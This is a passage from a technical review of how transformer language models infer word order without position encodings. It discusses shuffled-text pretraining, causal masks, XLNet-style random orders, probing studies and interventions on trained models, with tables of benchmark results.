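| Normal text | 91.3 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 91.0 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Words shuffled across 512 tokens | 90.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 |
| Normal text, NoPE | 87.8 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
| Words drawn by frequency alone | 85.6 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| None | 81.5 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Shuffling sentences lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across seven tasks, while omitting position encodings lowered it by about 18 points. Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked pretraining helps largely because the model learns which words occur together.

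This experiment keeps the attention and the objective the same throughout, so it can't show which of them causes the bag-of-words behaviour. It does separate two handicaps that always occur together in a NoPE model, which learns from text without order and can't register order afterwards. Shuffling across 512 tokens leaves roughly the information that a NoPE model gets from normal text, yet the model trained on shuffled text scored 20 points higher on PAWS. Its position vectors allowed it to learn about order during fine-tuning.

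These benchmark scores also make word order look less important for the masked objective than it is. The researchers hid one verb at a time and checked whether the model preferred the correct singular or plural form, in sentences with another noun between subject and verb. The normal model was right 91 per cent of the time and the shuffled model 59 per cent, where chance is 50. Predicting even a single hidden word can therefore require word order, although an average over all words may hide this.

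Their NoPE model had the highest perplexity of all the pretrained models, higher even than the model trained on words sampled by frequency. A NoPE model can also use word frequencies, so its higher perplexity hints that it was poorly trained. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the frequency-based text kept names and the pieces of each word together, which gave that model some word order to use.

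### Word order left over after shuffling

*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, by Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, replied that the shuffled text still contained information about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together and in order. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. Even shuffling after the split leaves a weak clue, because words typical of short sentences rarely appear at high positions.

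Experiments with small models confirmed the last of these. The learned position vectors showed no pattern when the researchers drew all words from one frequency distribution, but nearby positions acquired similar vectors when they used one distribution for short sentences and another for long ones.

They also trained linear probes on the large models' final layer to predict a word's position in a normal sentence. $R^2$ (the share of variance that the probe explains) was 0.68 for the normal model, 0.60 for the shuffled one and 0.03 for NoPE. The 0.60 may not show that the shuffled model learned English word order. If the model reads the test sentences in their normal order, its position vectors already encode each word's position, whatever it learned in training. Its attention is stronger evidence, because even in the lowest layer it tended to attend to neighbouring tokens, which it could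 only have learned from text in which neighbours were informative.

On harder benchmarks, Ravishankar and colleagues found larger losses from shuffling:

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (questions about a passage), F1 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions), accuracy | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to), accuracy | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
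| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a news summary), F1 | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

Tasks like WinoGrande are designed to require word order. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", only the arrangement of the words shows who did the explaining. ReCoRD and WinoGrande, which account for much of the drop in performance from shuffling, also exclude examples that a model could solve from word associations.

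A model can't easily learn to use positions after pretraining. Adding random, trainable position vectors to the NoPE model just before fine-tuning didn't improve scores, except slightly on MNLI, where adding plain noise had a similar effect. Shuffled pretraining must therefore have taught the other models something about using position vectors. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) later found the same ranking on word analogies, with a substantial drop for NoPE and only slight differences among the shuffled models, but described the proposed explanations as still unvalidated.

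### Masked training with causal attention in the first layers

Only one of these experiments holds the masked objective fixed and changes the attention mask. In *Lost or Liberated?*, a short, undated preprint, Zaratiana trained four 16-layer models to fill in hidden tokens in web text. One of them, MaskNoPE, has no position encoding and uses a causal mask in its first layers, followed by ordinary bidirectional layers.

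In "[MASK] bites [MASK]", the first [MASK] can attend only to itself in a causal layer, while the last can attend to all three tokens. Their vectors therefore differ after one layer, and the bidirectional layers can build on the difference. (Several [MASK] tokens at the very start of a text would still share one prediction, unless a BOS token preceded them.)

GLUE scores use accuracy for most tasks and correlations for others, such as CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, and STS-B, which tests how similar two sentences are:

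| Model | Masked-token loss, nats | MNLI | STS-B | CoLA | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute encoding | 2.11 | 81.7 | 86.6 | 46.1 | 78.5 |
| RoPE | 2.10 | 80.7 | 84.7 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| NoPE | 5.58 | 62.1 | 72.1 | 12.4 | 64.9 |
| MaskNoPE | 2.10 | 62.9 | 57.6 | 1.4 | 62.3 |

Putting a causal mask in the first layers removed the entire 3.5-nat penalty. The masked objective therefore can't cause the bag-of-words behaviour on its own, since MaskNoPE was trained on that objective and didn't show the behaviour. Lasri and colleagues' results show that the task determines how much the behaviour hurts performance.

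The GLUE scores are harder to understand, because MaskNoPE predicted hidden words as well as the models with encodings but, after fine-tuning, did slightly worse on average than plain NoPE. Zaratiana concludes that pretraining loss doesn't always predict performance on other tasks, but doesn't propose a mechanism.

A mistake in fine-tuning could produce this pattern. If the fine-tuning code left out the causal mask, MaskNoPE would become an ordinary NoPE model with parameters unsuited to it. Most of MaskNoPE's scores are within about a point of NoPE's, and its CoLA correlation is close to zero. Nothing in the preprint confirms this explanation, but shuffling the words in the test sentences would be an easy check. If the answers never changed, the fine-tuned model would be ignoring word order.

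Another possible cause is the token used to predict the answer, which in BERT-style models is usually a special token at the start of the text. Under a causal mask, that token can attend only to itself, so it would reach the bidirectional layers with no information from the rest of the sentence. How much this lowers performance would depend on the number of causal layers, which the preprint doesn't give. The default fine-tuning settings may also have suited models with position encodings better.

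It's also possible that order recovered from the mask is good enough for guessing hidden words but not for judging whole sentences. Le Scao and colleagues' comparison makes that less likely, because causal NoPE models averaged within half a point of models with learned position encodings over 27 tasks, though without fine-tuning.

Each model trained for only 12 hours on one graphics processor, and Zaratiana reports no repeat runs. The difference in loss is far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences on GLUE could be. A replication that varied the number of causal layers and checked the fine-tuning would take little compute.

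### A causal mask over a random order

MaskNoPE's mask works because it follows the order of the text. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, used a causal mask that doesn't. Their model predicts tokens in a random order, drawn afresh for each text, so that over many texts it learns to use context on both sides. If the order for a text of four tokens is 3, 2, 4, 1, the permitted attention is

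$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a row for each attending position in the text. The third token attends only to itself, the second to itself and the third, and so on.

Without position encodings, a model could use this mask in the usual way to rank the tokens from first to last predicted, but it couldn't tell that the order was 3, 2, 4, 1, with the first token predicted coming third in the text. Because the ranking is random and independent of the text, it gives no information about word order, and the model would treat the text as a bag of words despite its causal mask. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the position encodings of the original text and permute only the order of prediction.

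(A single shuffled order, reused for every text, would be different. The first token in the ranking would always come from the same place, so a model could learn which rank corresponds to which position.)

Random orders also make the target's position ambiguous, whereas a left-to-right model always predicts the next position. If an order starts with "bites", the middle word of a three-word text, either the first or the last word may come next, and a standard network would give the same prediction for both. XLNet solves this with two vectors at each position. One contains the token and its position, and later predictions can attend to it. The other contains the position but not the token, and the model uses it to predict that token. Training was slow to converge, so XLNet predicts only about the last sixth of each order.

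*A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) describes XLNet's training as masked language modelling with random attention masks. *Probabilistically Masked Language Model Capable of Autoregressive Generation in Arbitrary Word Order* (2020) approximates XLNet's objective using a bidirectional transformer with no causal mask, and reports text of similar quality to GPT's.

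Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, bring the method closer to current models. They train a GPT-2-style causal decoder on every token of each random order $\sigma$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(x_{\sigma_i} \mid x_{\sigma_1}, \ldots, x_{\sigma_{i-1}})\right],$$

which earlier work had proved equivalent to the masked diffusion loss. The decoder receives each token, that token's position in the text and the position of the token to predict. To illustrate why the last is necessary, they give the sentence "She put the _ in the _", where the first gap calls for something movable and the second for a container or a place. The best results came from using the target position to adjust the normalisation in every layer.

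The mask affects the predictions even when the model is given all these positions. A bidirectional model makes the same prediction whatever order its context tokens are fed in, as long as each token keeps its position encoding. A causal decoder's prediction can change with that order, so it has many more cases to learn. For a text of $n$ tokens, a bidirectional model has $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ combinations of target and context to learn, while a causal decoder has about $e \cdot n!$, because each ordering of the same context counts separately. For ten tokens, that is 5,120 combinations for the bidirectional model and 9.9 million for the causal one.

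To measure the effect, Xue and colleagues gave the decoder the same context in several orders and averaged the predicted probabilities. The table shows perplexity for models of about 350 million parameters, with SEDD and RADD as the bidirectional diffusion models:

| Model | WikiText-103 | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, one context order | 32.38 | 49.79 | 101.01 |
| Causal, average over 8 orders | 29.46 | 45.08 | 87.74 |
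| Causal, average over 64 orders | 28.98 | 44.31 | 85.75 |
| SEDD | 29.98 | 42.77 | 87.12 |
| RADD | 28.51 | 41.96 | 79.06 |

Averaging over 64 orders lowers the loss on WikiText-103 by 0.11 nats. The causal mask here supplies an order unrelated to the text, and the model does better once averaging cancels that order's influence. Even with averaging, it remains behind the bidirectional model RADD on all five datasets tested, although the researchers write that averaging closes the gap with bidirectional models. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because the causal model saw 10 per cent of its training texts in left-to-right order.

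### Which combinations researchers have tested

The most useful missing experiment would train a bidirectional NoPE model to predict the next token and compare it directly with causal NoPE models. The model would need a separate pass for each prefix so that it couldn't see the token it was predicting, which would take a lot of compute but is feasible. Xue and colleagues cite ENTP, a 2024 method that predicts next tokens with full attention, as a hint that full attention may even have advantages for left-to-right generation. They also describe CARD, a 2026 model that combines masked diffusion with strictly causal attention. Training CARD without position encodings would show whether the causal mask can supply word order when any fraction of the text may be hidden.

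In the table, "tested" means that someone has trained a model without position encodings on that combination. Nobody appears to have trained one on the other combinations.

| Attention mask | Next token | Fixed share of tokens hidden | Every masking rate, or any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, in text order | Tested: small penalty (Haviv and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested; CARD uses this combination |
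| Causal in the first layers, then bidirectional | Unsuitable: later layers could copy the answer | Tested once: no penalty in loss, low GLUE scores (Zaratiana) | Not tested |
| Bidirectional | Not tested; equivariance predicts the current token plus a bag of words | Tested: penalty grows with the number of hidden words (Lasri and colleagues) | Not tested; equivariance predicts a bag of words |
| Causal, in random order | Does not apply | Not tested; XLNet uses encodings | Not tested; Xue and colleagues use encodings |

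## How causal models without position encodings compute position

Two masked layers can distinguish "dog bites man" from "bites dog man", but the proof of this doesn't establish what a trained model computes. Haviv and colleagues looked for position information inside their 1.3-billion-parameter causal models, trained on 1,024-token sequences from the Pile.

### Probes for absolute position

Each layer of each model had its own trained probe, a two-layer feed-forward network that takes the vector at one position and predicts which of 1,024 positions it came from. The language models' parameters stayed fixed. Each probe's score was the average distance between the predicted position and the true one. A probe that always guessed the middle of the sequence would be off by about 256 places on average.

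In the NoPE model, the probes start no better than chance. Within four layers they recover approximate position more accurately than the probes for ALiBi, and by the middle of the network they are about as accurate as the probes for learned encodings. Accuracy falls in the last layers of every model, perhaps because the exact index helps little in choosing the next word. The probes test for absolute position, not distance, so ALiBi's weaker result doesn't mean that it conveys order badly.

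The best NoPE probe predicts position accurately near the start of a sequence and less precisely further on. This imprecision seems to do little harm to the model's text predictions at these lengths. When Haviv and colleagues divided each sequence into eight segments, the NoPE model predicted the text in each segment about as well as the model with learned encodings, or slightly worse.

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens precede each position. Later papers propose three ways the vectors could encode position: an attention head could count tokens from a marked first token, the vectors could shrink as attention averages over more tokens, or vectors at nearby positions could resemble each other.

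### Counting from a marked first token

Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that counting is possible by writing down weights that do it. Their construction reserves three entries of the residual stream. The first entry is 1 for every token. The second is 1 for the BOS token and 0 for all others, and the third starts empty. One head in the first layer builds its keys from the first entry alone, so all the keys are equal and position $t$ gives each of its $t$ available tokens a weight of $1/t$. The head's values copy the second entry. Its output is therefore

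$$o_t = \frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \cdots + 0) = \frac{1}{t},$$

which it writes into the third entry. For a BOS token followed by "dog bites man", the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. The feed-forward network can then convert $1/t$ into $t$.

Their second theorem builds relative position from these stored numbers. A head in any later layer can include the entries $(1, -t)$ in its query and $(i, 1)$ in its key, which gives

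$$q_t \cdot k_i = \text{content terms} + i - t.$$

At "man", in position 4, the scores of the four tokens change by −3, −2, −1 and 0. This is ALiBi's penalty with a slope of 1, and scaling the weights would change the slope. The feed-forward network could also store the sine and cosine of a multiple of the position. The same kind of product would then give $\cos\omega t \cos\omega i + \sin\omega t \sin\omega i = \cos\omega(t - i)$, a periodic function of distance.

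Both theorems show only that suitable weights exist. The construction requires a recognisable first token, one head that spreads its attention evenly, a sufficiently wide feed-forward network and later layers that do not change the three entries. It also requires precise arithmetic, because neighbouring outputs differ by about 0.009 at position 10 but only about 0.000001 at position 1,000. To recover $t$ from $1/t$, the feed-forward network must magnify these differences by a factor of about $t^2$. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values near 0.001 are about 0.0000076 apart, so roughly eight consecutive positions near position 1,000 would share one value.

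Rounding also limits counting in principle. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) treats a head as updating two running sums from left to right, the numerator and denominator of the softmax average. At fixed precision, adding a small number to a large enough sum leaves it unchanged. If every token adds 1 to the denominator, a bfloat16 sum stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. The counter would then output 1/256 at every later position. A sum in the standard 32-bit format would stop at about 16.8 million.

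Nowak and colleagues prove that no causal NoPE model with fixed precision and this order of evaluation can decide, at every length, whether a text has an even number of tokens. More layers or heads don't help. The theorem covers exact answers on arbitrarily long texts, so a model could still count well enough within an ordinary context window.

### The shrinking variance of averages

A model may not need a marker. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, point out that an average over many unrelated vectors tends to be shorter than an average over few. Suppose that each token has a value of +1 or −1 with equal probability. One such value has a variance of 1. The average of two is −1, 0, 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.5, and the average of four has a variance of 0.25. For $t$ independent values with variance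 $s^2$,

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\right) = \frac{1}{t^2} \cdot t\,s^2 = \frac{s^2}{t}.$$

If a causal head attends evenly, the size of its output therefore indicates roughly how many tokens it has averaged.

An untrained model attends almost evenly because its attention scores are small. Chi and colleagues used GPT-2's standard initialization, which draws weights at random with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.02, in a model with $d = 768$ entries per vector and 12 heads. The scaled scores then have a variance of only 0.0079. At position $t$, each entry of the attention output has variance $d^2\sigma^4/t$, or $0.094/t$, which is 0.0094 at position 10 and 0.00018 at position 512.

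The signal fades because the variance levels off, and Chi and colleagues use this to explain why Haviv and colleagues' probe becomes less precise late in the sequence. Even if all 768 entries were independent, estimating their variance from a single vector would carry an error of about 5 per cent. That corresponds to half a place at position 10 and about 25 places at position 512.

To test whether the architecture produces this signal without learning, Chi and colleagues froze a 12-layer causal model with random weights and trained only a probe. They fed the model sequences of 512 random vectors instead of token embeddings, so that the probe couldn't memorise the inputs. Always guessing the middle of the sequence would give an average error of 128 places. The probe recovered position and became more accurate as the number of layers increased. These sequences had no fixed first token, so counting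 from a marker can't explain the result.

The signal survives layer normalisation because the model first adds the attention output to the token's own vector. That vector has a variance of 0.0004 at every position, while the variance of the attention output shrinks at later positions. The token's own vector therefore contributes 4 per cent of the total variance at position 10, 30 per cent at position 100 and 68 per cent at position 500. Normalisation rescales every vector to the same total variance but doesn't change these proportions.

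Chi and colleagues also derive the effect on a single entry. After normalisation, entry $j$ has the variance

$$\frac{t\sigma^2 + c_j}{t\sigma^2 + d^2\sigma^4},$$

where $c_j$ depends on the random weights leading to that entry and is $d^2\sigma^4$ on average. If $c_j$ is 1.5 times this average, the variance falls from 1.48 at position 10 to 1.35 at position 100 and 1.16 at position 500. Entries with a below-average $c_j$ rise towards 1 instead. Only an entry with exactly the average $c_j$ carries no position signal of this kind.

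The analysis so far describes an untrained model. Chi and colleagues also trained a 12-layer NoPE model with 162 million parameters on web text. Its lowest layer still attended almost evenly and showed variance that fell with position, but the higher layers did not match the theory. The signal therefore remains available after training, though this experiment does not show that the model uses it.

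Real text also repeats words, whereas the theory assumes every token is different. Suppose two randomly chosen tokens match 1 per cent of the time. The variance of the average at position $t$, relative to that of a single token, is then $0.01 + 0.99/t$. It falls by less than 5 per cent between positions 1,000 and 2,000, compared with 50 per cent if no token ever repeats. Chi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest correcting the estimate with word frequencies.

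They also argue that BERT fails without position encodings because bidirectional attention averages over the whole text at every position, which gives every position the same variance. This is correct, but it doesn't favour the variance account over the others, because bidirectional attention without encodings can't produce any signal of position.

### The similarity of neighbouring vectors

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* starts from the same running averages but compares them with each other. The averages at positions $t$ and $t + k$ share their first $t$ tokens. If the token vectors are independent and have unit variance, the two averages have a covariance of $1/(t+k)$ and variances of $1/t$ and $1/(t+k)$. Their correlation is

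$$\frac{1/(t+k)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{t} \cdot \frac{1}{t+k}}} = \sqrt{\frac{t}{t+k}},$$

which is Dawes and colleagues' formula for a global NoPE layer in different notation. Positions 10 and 11 have a correlation of 0.95, while 10 and 20 have 0.71. But 500 and 1,000 also have 0.71, because only the ratio of the two positions matters. The signal can therefore show which of two earlier tokens is nearer, but it doesn't give the distance in tokens unless the model also has an estimate of its own position.

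A later layer that gives higher scores to similar vectors needs normalisation to favour nearer tokens. The covariance between the running averages at positions $t$ and $t+k$ is $1/(t+k)$, which depends only on the later position. Without normalisation, a query would therefore give every earlier running average the same expected score. Putting the vectors on the same scale makes the nearer ones score higher. The paper's derivation leaves this case out because it compares one earlier vector with two later ones, whereas a causal query compares one later vector with many earlier ones.

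The measurements don't depend on that derivation. The researchers trained small NoPE models on four tasks that require order: adding three-digit numbers, reversing a string of digits, finding where a digit first occurs, and stating how a string has been rearranged. They then took pairs of earlier positions and counted how often the nearer one had the more similar vector. Random vectors would score about 0.5. They scored the variance in a similar way, by how consistently it put the positions in order. Averaged over the four tasks, the scores were:

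| Signal | Token embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, untrained | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity, trained | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Variance, untrained | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Variance, trained | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

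Both signals appear after a single causal layer, before any training. On average across tasks, training weakens both in the upper layers, and it weakens variance more. But on the digit-finding task, variance ordered the positions better than similarity did in five of the six layers.

The pattern depends on the size of the starting weights. When their standard deviation was 0.2 instead of 0.02, the similarity score in the first layer fell to 0.55. Larger weights produce larger attention scores, so heads concentrate on a few tokens instead of averaging over all of them. Chi and colleagues found that, at 0.2, variance still fell with position but no longer closely matched their formula.

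The researchers also trained probes to predict position from one of three inputs: the whole vector, its variance, or its similarity to the vector at the last position. They trained the probes on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on the digits 0 to 4 to discourage memorising. Similarity gave the best predictions in almost every layer, before and after training. In the trained models, variance gave worse predictions than the whole vector from layer 2 upwards.

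This comparison favours similarity in one respect, because a causal model can't compare position 5 with the last position until it reaches the last position. The similarity probe therefore measures what the model could compute about earlier tokens at the final token, and doesn't show that an earlier token's vector contains its own position. The whole-vector probe tests that more directly, and it did worst of the three on the untrained models. However, Chi and colleagues' probe did recover position from the vectors of an untrained model. The probes' training inputs may explain the difference, since a probe trained on only five digits could learn features specific to those digits, whereas Chi and colleagues used random vectors.

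The paper concludes that neither similarity nor variance is likely to fully explain how these models solve their tasks without error, because a probe cannot recover position perfectly from either. That is a high standard, since a model can reverse a string without storing every position in a form that one probe can read.

### Random weights, repeated tokens and a missing first token

The three accounts make different predictions when their assumptions fail:

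| | Counting | Shrinking variance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | A fixed first token and an evenly attending head | Varied tokens and fairly even attention | Varied tokens, fairly even attention and normalisation |
| Gives | Absolute position, from which later layers can compute distance | Absolute position | Which tokens are nearer |
| Random weights | Only a weak trace of the first token's share | Signal present | Signal present |
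| One token repeated, no BOS token | No signal | No signal | No signal |
| Varied text, no fixed first token | Fails | Works | Works |

On a single repeated token all three fail together, since every position then has the same vector, as *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* also proves. A BOS token followed by one repeated word is a more useful test. The counter still gives $1/t$. If the two tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the squared length of the running average is

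$$\frac{1 + (t-1)^2}{t^2},$$

which is 1 at the BOS token, 0.5 at position 2, 0.56 at position 3 and 0.82 at position 10. The average shrinks once and then grows, so a model that took shorter vectors for later positions would get the order backwards. Similarity would still rank the tokens correctly, because each new word turns the average a little further in the same direction. Nobody appears to have used such texts to find out which signal a trained model relies on.

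Kazemnejad and colleagues don't consider the need for a BOS token a problem in practice, because prompts often begin with instructions that can take its place. An ordinary first word is a worse marker, since it may occur again. If "the" is the marker in "the dog chased the cat", the counter gives 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4, so positions 2 and 4 get the same value.

*StableMask* (2024) removes the need for a marker by changing the mask. Hidden later positions add small terms to the softmax denominator but contribute no values, so the weights on the visible tokens sum to less than 1. In a text of $n$ tokens, the first layer can then output

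$$\xi_i = \frac{i}{i + \sum_{j=i}^{n-1} e^{-j\gamma}}$$

at position $i$, where $\gamma$ controls how small the extra terms are. If $\gamma$ were 0, this would be exactly $i/n$. The result for repeated tokens doesn't apply, because it assumes weights that sum to 1. This is a repair to the architecture, however, and an ordinary NoPE model doesn't have it.

### Absolute position, relative position or a bias towards the start

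Haviv and colleagues' probes recover absolute position, but Kazemnejad and colleagues think that trained NoPE models mainly use relative position. They fed the same commands from the SCAN benchmark to models with different encodings and measured how much their attention weights differed in each layer. The NoPE model's attention weights were closest to those of the model with T5's relative bias and furthest from those of the models with absolute encodings and RoPE.

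The two findings are compatible, since a model can compute distance from stored positions. The attention comparison is also rather indirect, because for each layer it uses only the most similar pair of heads, one from each model. Two models would count as close if each had a head that attended mainly to the first token, even if their other heads had nothing in common.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, doubt that the mask leads a model to imitate any encoding. They argue that it simply gives early tokens more influence. Suppose that every head attends evenly to "dog bites man". After one layer, each word supplies a third of the vector at "man". After two layers the shares are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, because "dog" also contributes through the vector at "bites". After three layers they are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. Wu and colleagues prove that the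 first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. After $\ell$ layers, token $j$ has a share of at most

$$C\,(1 - (j-1)\varepsilon)^{\ell}$$

for every $j$ after the first, where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1.

The network in this proof has no residual connections or feed-forward layers. A residual connection adds each token's own vector back at every layer, which should slow the drift towards the first token. Wu and colleagues also report controlled experiments in which causal NoPE models were biased only towards the beginning of the sequence, and they conclude that the mask doesn't simulate a position encoding.

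But a bias towards the first token can itself convey position. In the example, after two layers, "dog" supplies all of the vector at position 1, 0.75 of the vector at position 2 and 0.61 at position 3. If a model can recognise the first token's contribution, these shares work like the $1/t$ counter. The theorem may therefore describe how an effect arises by default, and the counting account how a trained model could use that same effect. Wu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence against an imitated encoding than the theorem is, but they must be weighed against Haviv and colleagues' probes, which detected approximate position well beyond the first few tokens.

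### Interventions on trained models

Neither Haviv and colleagues' probes nor their shuffling test shows that a model uses the position information in its vectors. That takes an intervention.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, ran such interventions on a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors at each position and layer over 32,000 texts. This average, which they call the positional vector, depends on the position and not on any particular text. The rest of each vector represents the content.

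After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer, the vectors differed across the whole sequence. This fits a signal like $1/t$, which changes quickly at first and then flattens. Later layers can spread this signal out more evenly. In a version with 512-token windows, the number of distinct positional vectors grew by 512 with each layer, as expected if position information spreads from the start of the text.

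Dong and colleagues then removed parts of the vectors of selected tokens inside the attention layers and measured perplexity:

| Removed | NoPE | RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.56 | 6.06 |
| Positional vectors of tokens 1–4 | over 1,000 | 12.28 |
| Content of tokens 1–4 | 8.20 | 6.63 |
| Positional vectors of tokens 4–256 | 13.36 | 6.24 |
| Content of tokens 4–256 | 10.55 | 6.85 |

In the NoPE model, removing the positional vectors of the first four tokens also changed those of tokens beyond position 256 almost completely. Their average similarity to the originals was −0.18, compared with 0.85 in the RoPE model. Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens anchor the positions of the rest. They describe the effect of changing later tokens as slight, but removing the positional vectors of tokens 4 to 256 raised the NoPE model's loss by 0.57 nats.

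Lost position information may not be the only cause of the collapse in the second row. The first tokens in these models also act as attention sinks, receiving a large share of attention regardless of their content. Removing their positional vectors could disrupt every head that relies on a sink. If the texts began with a BOS token, the damage would be greater, because the first token's vector would be the same in every text and the subtraction would delete all of it.

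A second intervention removed the positional vectors from queries and keys. In the NoPE model, this largely eliminated the attention sinks and the tendency to attend less to distant tokens. Under the similarity account, nearby vectors resemble each other because they average over the same words of the same text. The positional vectors are averages over thousands of texts, so subtracting them should preserve most of that resemblance and leave the variance around the average unchanged. The preference for nearby tokens largely disappeared anyway, so by these layers it seems to depend on position vectors that are the same for every text, as the counting account predicts. Lower layers could still have computed those vectors from variance or similarity.

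Dong and colleagues also replaced positional vectors instead of deleting them. On texts longer than the training length, the NoPE model's positional vectors drift away from those it had in training. Replacing them in certain layers with interpolated versions of the training vectors let the model handle longer texts without further training. Restoring performance is stronger evidence than reducing it, because many kinds of damage could raise perplexity.

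These results come from an unusual NoPE model. Dong and colleagues made it by removing the position encoding from TinyLlama, which had been trained with RoPE, and continuing training for 50 billion tokens. Some of its heads may have kept attention patterns that they learned with RoPE. Its loss was 0.22 nats higher than that of the RoPE version, a much larger gap than for the NoPE model of similar size that was trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

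*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) examined models with explicit position encodings, in which some entries of the residual stream change steadily with position. Reducing the position numbers given to tokens 400 to 600 barely affected those entries, but changing the mask so that these tokens couldn't attend to the first 400 altered the entries substantially. This suggests that the mask produces most of this position signal even when the model has an explicit encoding.

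No comparable intervention appears to have tested the variance account. A test could take the first layer's attention output at position 500 of a trained NoPE model, rescale it to the size typical of position 50, and check whether later layers process the token as if it came earlier. If attention and predictions didn't change, the shrinking variance would be an unused by-product of averaging.

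## What the causal mask adds when rotary encodings are present

Most deployed causal models use RoPE as well as a causal mask. Under RoPE, the attention score between two given vectors depends only on how far apart they are in the text. If scores or attention weights still change when the same two words move along the text at a fixed distance, something other than the rotations must cause the change, and the mask is the main candidate.

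### A layer without learned parameters

In *Behind RoPE*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) first work out how the causal mask affects attention scores without RoPE. Their layer has no learned matrices or feed-forward network. Each token's vector, scaled to length 1, serves as query, key and value, and the layer adds the attention output to the original vector. In the input, any two different tokens have the same expected inner product, $\alpha$, regardless of their positions, so the input contains no information about order.

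Take $\alpha = 0$, which means that different tokens have perpendicular vectors. In the first layer, each token scores 1 against itself and 0 against the others. The softmax at position $i$ therefore gives a weight of $e/(e+i-1)$ to the current token and $1/(e+i-1)$ to each earlier one. The resulting vectors satisfy

$$x_i \cdot x_j = \frac{2}{e+i-1} \;\; (j < i), \qquad \lVert x_j \rVert^2 = \left(1 + \frac{e}{e+j-1}\right)^2 + \frac{j-1}{(e+j-1)^2}.$$

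As with the running averages in NoPE models, the inner product depends only on the later position, so any preference among earlier tokens must come from normalisation. The vectors get shorter along the text, from 2 at position 1 to 1.75 at position 2 and 1.60 at position 3, so rescaling them to the same length raises the scores of later keys. For a query at position 4, the scores of the four tokens are 0.116, 0.133, 0.145 and 1. Kim and colleagues prove that second-layer scores rise strictly towards the query whenever $0 \le \alpha < 1$.

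They compare this pattern to an ordinary position encoding, which favours nearby tokens. The resemblance is loose, because for a given query the score depends on how far the key is from the *start* of the text. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a query far into a long text, their formula gives scores of 0.32 for the first token, 0.45 for the tenth and 0.49 for the hundredth, approaching a limit of 0.50. For a query at position 1,000, the tokens 10 and 500 places back get almost the same score. In this layer, the mask mostly lowers the scores of the first few tokens.

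Training can strengthen the pattern. Kim and colleagues trained a NoPE model with 1.5 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Its token embeddings were nearly perpendicular, which should have produced only a faint pattern in the second layer, but the pattern there was strong. They attribute its strength to the learned matrices. They couldn't explain why the first feed-forward network reversed the pattern or why the next normalisation restored it.

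Wu and colleagues found that the mask favours early tokens. This is compatible with the previous result because they measured how much each original token contributes after many layers, not which tokens a single layer favours. Suppose that in each of two layers "man" gives weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to "dog", "bites" and itself, while "bites" gives 0.4 to "dog" and 0.6 to itself. After the second layer, "dog" supplies 0.42 of the vector at "man", "bites" 0.33 and "man" 0.25, although both words give "dog" the least weight in each layer. Wu and colleagues show that the distance penalties of relative encodings counteract this accumulation, but in their experiments these encodings only partly offset the bias towards the start.

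### Scores in models that use RoPE

Kim and colleagues then added RoPE to the parameter-free model. To isolate what the rotations couldn't explain, they subtracted from each score the average for all pairs at the same distance. From the second layer on, a pattern remained that depended on absolute position. It disappeared when they removed the mask.

They found a similar remainder in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. It was absent in the first layer but present in later ones. Its values were roughly between −1 and 1, while the attention scores were typically between −10 and 10. Raising a token's score by one point multiplies its weight by 2.7 relative to the others, so the effect isn't negligible.

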